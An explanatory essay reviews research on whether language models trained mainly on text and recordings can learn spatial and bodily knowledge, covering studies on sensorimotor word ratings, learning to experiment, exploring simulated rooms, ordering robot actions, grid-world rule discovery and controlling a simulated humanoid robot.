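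- seven non-sensorimotor scales, such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the thing is
- six sensory scales, such as how much people experience it by sight, touch or smell
- five motor scales, for how much they experience it through actions of the hand and arm, foot and leg, mouth and throat, torso, or the rest of the head

The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. They converted pictures and tables to text and adjusted the wording so that the answers came in a fixed format. Because the models kept answering that they had no body, the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

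Since people disagree with one another, the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between two people. Across the four models, a model agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with each other in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. This gap between the kinds of scale remained when the researchers controlled for how concrete each word was, so it wasn't due to abstract words.

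Training on images seemed to help. The more closely a scale was related to vision in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship explained about 70% of the differences in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. Touch improved as well as sight, which makes sense because a picture of a hedgehog suggests how it would feel. But GPT-4 probably differs from GPT-3.5 in more ways than training on images. All six sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4, although Gemini had also trained on images. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may produce much of the same improvement.

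The weak match on motor scales shows that these models were worse at predicting which body parts people associate with a word, but not that a learner has to move to find out. Xu and colleagues suggest that motor experience may depend more on having a body, or that people may just write about it less. For example, a novelist who writes that someone walked to the shop seldom adds that they used their legs. The ratings can't separate these explanations because a text-only model lacks both a body and the details that writers leave out.

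On the hand and arm scale, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with one another, which favors the second explanation or at least counts against a strict need for a body. Some of the gap also came from one weak model, PaLM, whose motor ratings were almost unrelated to people's. The ratings measure only a model's answers about human experience, not how it represents an action internally or whether it could perform one.

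### Which parts of up, down and distance text supplies

None of the 18 scales measures direction or distance. The closest is size, which Xu and colleagues counted as non-sensorimotor because it isn't tied to a particular sense or body part. GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people about size more than people agreed with each other, so text seems to be a good source for typical sizes. But the scale also covers abstract ideas, so it doesn't test only physical size.

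A model trained only on text can learn spatial relations and order fairly well. It can learn that "above" is the opposite of "below", that southwest is opposite northeast, and that one town lies between two others. It can also place most cities in roughly the right part of the world. It is less accurate about distances between places in the same country, and it could not learn from text about cups how many meters a cup is from a robot's gripper.

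A model trained only on text mainly lacks a connection between "up" and the physical world. Writers mention that rain falls down and smoke goes up, which ties these words to other words but not to anything a camera or balance sensor registers. Two examples were enough, in principle, to orient a compass on a grid because the grid had so few possible orientations. A robot's camera image has far more structure to match. A model that learned "far" from maps would also have to learn how the distances in its map correspond to the movements of a particular body. It could learn this from recorded movements, as V-JEPA 2 did, without collecting them itself.

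## How passively trained models perform when they must explore and act

A model trained only on recordings or text can still act after training. It can then look for facts that its training data lacked, such as how far a particular robot's hand moves on a given command, but only if it has learned how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can learn this from passive training, much as a student might by reading about other people's experiments.

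### Learning to experiment from recordings

The argument divides a task into two stages. The agent first runs experiments guaranteed to reveal how a system works, then uses the results to reach a goal. If the experiments follow a fixed routine, such as changing each variable in turn, an agent can learn the routine by imitation and repeat it on a system it has never encountered. The results will contain the information it needs, though it may still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

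Lampinen and colleagues tested this on simulated systems of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. In each episode, the agent got a new system and had five steps to experiment. At each step, it set one variable to 4 or −4 and saw all five values before and after. After these five steps, it had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The agent had learned only by predicting an expert program's actions in recordings, where the expert changed every variable once and then took the best action.

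The training data covered 1,277 possible patterns of influence, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test systems, E depended mainly on D, or on other variables that acted through D. The trained agent still earned close to the maximum reward, whereas an agent that had only learned which variables usually affect E would have ignored D.

Simpler rules could also earn some reward, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules. Two relied on correlations between variables. The third repeated whichever action had produced the highest value of the target, and the fourth picked the action that had changed the target most, reversing its sign if the target had fallen. The last two can miss the best action because negative values shrink to a fifth of their size in these systems. Suppose E starts at 0, and each unit of A adds 0.5 to it while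 each unit of D adds 1.5. Setting A to 4 raises E to 2, and setting D to −4 lowers E to −1.2 instead of −6. From these two results, both rules would choose A and get 2, although setting D to 4 would give 6. The agent's choices agreed with the expert's significantly more often than with those of any of the four rules.

The agent did much worse when it could only watch the variables fluctuate by themselves instead of changing them. It also coped less well with new systems when it was trained on 428 different patterns of influence instead of 1,277, and it did poorly with 195.

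### Learning by acting and acting after learning

This passive learner could learn how to experiment without acting, but it had to act to find out how each new system worked. Its network's weights didn't change during the test, and its memory held the results of its experiments until the episode ended.

The passive Atari agents did much worse when they had to act, probably because their recordings seldom included moves the active agent rated poorly, whereas the expert in this study tried every variable in every episode. The expert's recordings also contained interventions, so the result is consistent with the proofs that observation alone can leave a causal structure undetermined.

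Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations can help when the recordings are ambiguous. They trained agents on scenes where the rewarded object differed from the rest in color, shape and texture, so the agents couldn't tell which difference mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, even when other objects stood out in color or texture.

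They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, it could change an object's color, shape or texture and see whether choosing that object earned a reward. The four examples in its prompt covered games in which two of these properties determined the reward. Chinchilla could then identify the third property when it determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

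These systems were much simpler than a kitchen or an office, with a few variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models with some active training will generally develop more robust strategies.

### Exploring unfamiliar rooms

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can explore well enough to learn a layout. Each model explored three connected rooms with four objects in each. It was told the number of rooms and the names of the objects, but not where anything was. At each step it could turn, look ahead or go to an object in view, and it chose when to stop, up to a limit of 20 steps. One version of the test gave it pictures, and the other gave it text such as "chair is front-left and near".

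Each model then answered nine kinds of question. Some were about routes, such as what it would see after a series of moves. Others, such as giving the coordinates of every object, required a map. For comparison, the same models answered questions after receiving the record of a program that had explored the rooms systematically.

| Model | Version | After the program's exploration | After its own exploration |
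|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Pictures | 57.1% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Pictures | 60.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Pictures | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Text | 73.6% | 65.9% |

People who explored the scenes themselves scored 96.4% with pictures and 86.7% with text, but there were only three participants and five scenes of each kind.

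Zhang and colleagues cite Held and Hein's experiment with kittens as evidence that exploring actively teaches more than receiving the same information passively. Their own models did better when they didn't explore, but this doesn't contradict Held and Hein's result. The carried kitten saw nearly the same scene as its partner, whereas the models got better information from the program's record than from their own exploration. Their scores therefore dropped mainly because they explored poorly.

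GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, leaving rooms partly unexplored, and it often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all around a room before moving on. In the text version, a simple program that also looked all around each room needed only about nine steps, while GPT-5.2 averaged 11.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 13.5. When given the program's record, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%, both higher than after their own explorations.

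The researchers measured how much the models found out in the text version with

gain = 1 − Σ log₂ Cᵢ / (N · log₂ M)

where N is the number of objects, M is the number of places each could be at the start, and Cᵢ is the number of places where object i could still be. For two objects with 16 possible places each, the initial uncertainty is 8 bits. If the agent locates one object and narrows the other down to four places, 2 bits remain and the gain is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. By this measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found out more than GPT-5.2 but answered fewer questions correctly, so good exploration isn't enough.

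In the text version, GPT-5.2 performed 14.5 percentage points worse with two rooms when it had to explore for itself, and 20.5 points worse with four. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap shrank from 6.1 points to 3.5, so larger spaces don't always widen it.

### Asking a model for its map

At each step, Zhang and colleagues also prompted the model to write a map of the objects it had seen, with their positions and the directions they faced. They call this probing, but it examines the model's written output rather than its internal activity. The map seems to leave out some of the information the model uses to answer questions, since models answered slightly worse when they had to write it first. Still, models usually answered more questions correctly in scenes where their maps were better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.65.

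When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro received the true map, they answered about 95% of the questions correctly. So they could reason well about space with a correct map, and their main difficulty was building one. Their final maps scored about 80% in the text version, but in the picture version GPT-5.2's maps scored 32% and Gemini 3 Pro's scored 52%.

Some of this difference came from perception. When an object first came into view in the picture version, GPT-5.2 identified the direction the object faced only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Memory was another problem. After a model had placed an object on its map, its estimate of the object's position got worse at later steps in 44% of the researchers' checks for GPT-5.2 and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro.

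The researchers then moved or turned four objects without telling the models and let them explore again. With text, both models identified nearly all the changes. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 68% at identifying moved objects but only 14% at identifying turned ones, and it kept the old direction for 69% of the turned objects. Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Poor vision may explain part of it, because a model that can't detect which way a chair faces has little evidence for changing its estimate.

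### Putting actions and pictures in order

A model can also misunderstand actions that someone else chose and recorded. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ENACT* with recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities. They picked out moments when something changed, such as the robot grasping a drill, and described each change in words. In the forward task, a model received the first picture, the changes in the right order and the later pictures in random order, and had to sort the pictures. In the inverse task, it received the pictures in order and had to sort the changes.

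The table gives the share of neighboring steps that models and people matched correctly:

| | Forward, 3 pictures | Forward, 10 pictures | Inverse, 3 pictures | Inverse, 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 46.9% | 86.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 37.0% | 87.9% | 56.6% |
| People | 93.6% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to limited spatial memory. But the models had all the pictures in front of them, so they didn't have to remember anything out of view. Longer questions are also harder because two pictures can be arranged in only two orders, while nine can be arranged in 362,880. People stayed accurate despite this, which suggests that the models had particular trouble keeping track of many small changes. Most of GPT-5's errors involved missing a change or inferring one that hadn't happened.

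Some errors seem to reflect the models' training data, which probably show mostly what people see and do. GPT-5 mini mistook a change involving the robot's left hand for one involving its right hand 9.4% of the time, about twice as often as the reverse, possibly because most people are right-handed. It also did worse when the robot's camera had a wide-angle lens and, in the forward task, when the camera was half a meter higher. Changing the robot's color or the realism of the pictures barely affected its performance.

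The models never act in *ENACT*, which Wang and colleagues present as a test of embodied cognition, so it can't measure how well they would learn from the results of their own actions. It also doesn't compare them with a model that learned by acting. The nearest comparison is with Cosmos-Reason1, a small model trained on data about embodied tasks, which generally did better than models of similar size on sequences longer than five pictures.

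### Discovering the rules of a small world

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by experimenting in it. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. The player has no goal or reward, and can move, click on squares, wait or reset the world to its starting state.

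After exploring each world, the player must either fill in a hidden part of the grid, detect when one of the rules changes, or bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. Five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, took these tests, as did 517 people. The people did better in every world and on every kind of test. In the first version of the study, their overall score was 0.935 out of 1, according to PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding*.

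This comparison somewhat favored the people. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores, whereas each model had one attempt. People also saw colored grids, while the models read the color names as text.

People and models differed most in their use of resets. Suppose a plant grows after the player clicks on it twice. The clicks may have caused the growth, or the plant may have grown by itself. The player can find out by resetting the world and waiting for two steps without clicking. Resets made up 12.5% of people's actions, and waiting another 12.5%. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset, as someone would to test the effect of changing one thing.

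The models also sometimes kept relying on a rule they had inferred while exploring, even after noticing that the test contradicted it. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that resets cause better learning, since players who understand a world better may also use them more.

### Whether the problem is space, memory or exploration

The models did poorly for different reasons in different tests. In the text version of the rooms, GPT-5.2 scored about 15 points lower than people when it explored for itself, but about 4 points higher when it used the thorough program's record, so exploration accounts for its whole disadvantage. With pictures, it scored about 50 points lower than people, and using the program's record closed only 11 points of that gap. Most of the gap came from problems with perceiving objects and keeping the map accurate. AutumnBench gave the models exact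 descriptions of each grid, so poor vision can't explain their results, but weak experiments and a failure to revise beliefs might.

The newest models in these three studies date from 2025, and later models explore much better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where an agent must work out its goal and how to reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September 2026, used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

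GPT-6 Astra's results also show how much memory matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The second run used a lower effort setting, so extra effort can't explain the improvement. A model that seems to explore badly may therefore just be losing track of what it has already worked out. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure how well a model represents distance or direction, so it can't show whether the problems with building maps from pictures remain.

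### Controlling a simulated humanoid

To control a robot, a model must also connect what it sees with the movements of a particular body. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten more scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

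GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

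The practice episodes let a model learn by acting even though its weights don't change. For example, it could record in its notes how far the hand moves on a given command. Comparing scores with and without the notes would show how much the model learned from practice. Giving it another model's notes would be equivalent to a yoked control.

Success also depends on how much of the movement the language model has to control. In tests that predate GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. With such a controller, a model can choose a good route without knowing how to keep the robot balanced.

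Results on real robots are also improving quickly. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after five attempts. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a test of 16 tasks on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. General language models now hold the top two places in the ranking of robot-control systems in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

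### Models that are no longer purely passive

Today's leading language models learn partly from the results of their own actions. Vedder explains in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that developers first train them to imitate text and other data, then use reinforcement learning in specially designed environments. In a software environment, for example, a model may edit a program, run it and receive a reward if it works. Chinchilla had no such training, so its success at the text game is better evidence for passive learning than GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the humanoid, although the game was far simpler.

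Reinforcement learning may well have improved models' exploration. A programmer who changes one line and reruns the program is doing much the same as an AutumnBench player who resets the world and changes one action. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that models can also learn this method from written accounts of debugging. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and memory, so a fairer comparison would test the same model, with the same memory, before and after reinforcement learning.

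The models' failures are also weaker evidence against passive learning than they seem, because the reasoning models that explored poorly in 2025, such as o3 and GPT-5.2, had also been trained with reinforcement learning. That training gave them practice at acting in software, but it evidently didn't teach them to explore rooms thoroughly, so passive training can't fully explain their failures.

Software environments let a model act and see the effects, but they needn't include a body. If GPT-6.2 Astra's training involved no robots, its results show that a model can learn enough about space to control a humanoid in many tasks after only a few practice episodes with a body. If the training included simulated robots or recordings of real ones, the results don't show this, because the model could have learned some of what it knows about how bodies move from them.
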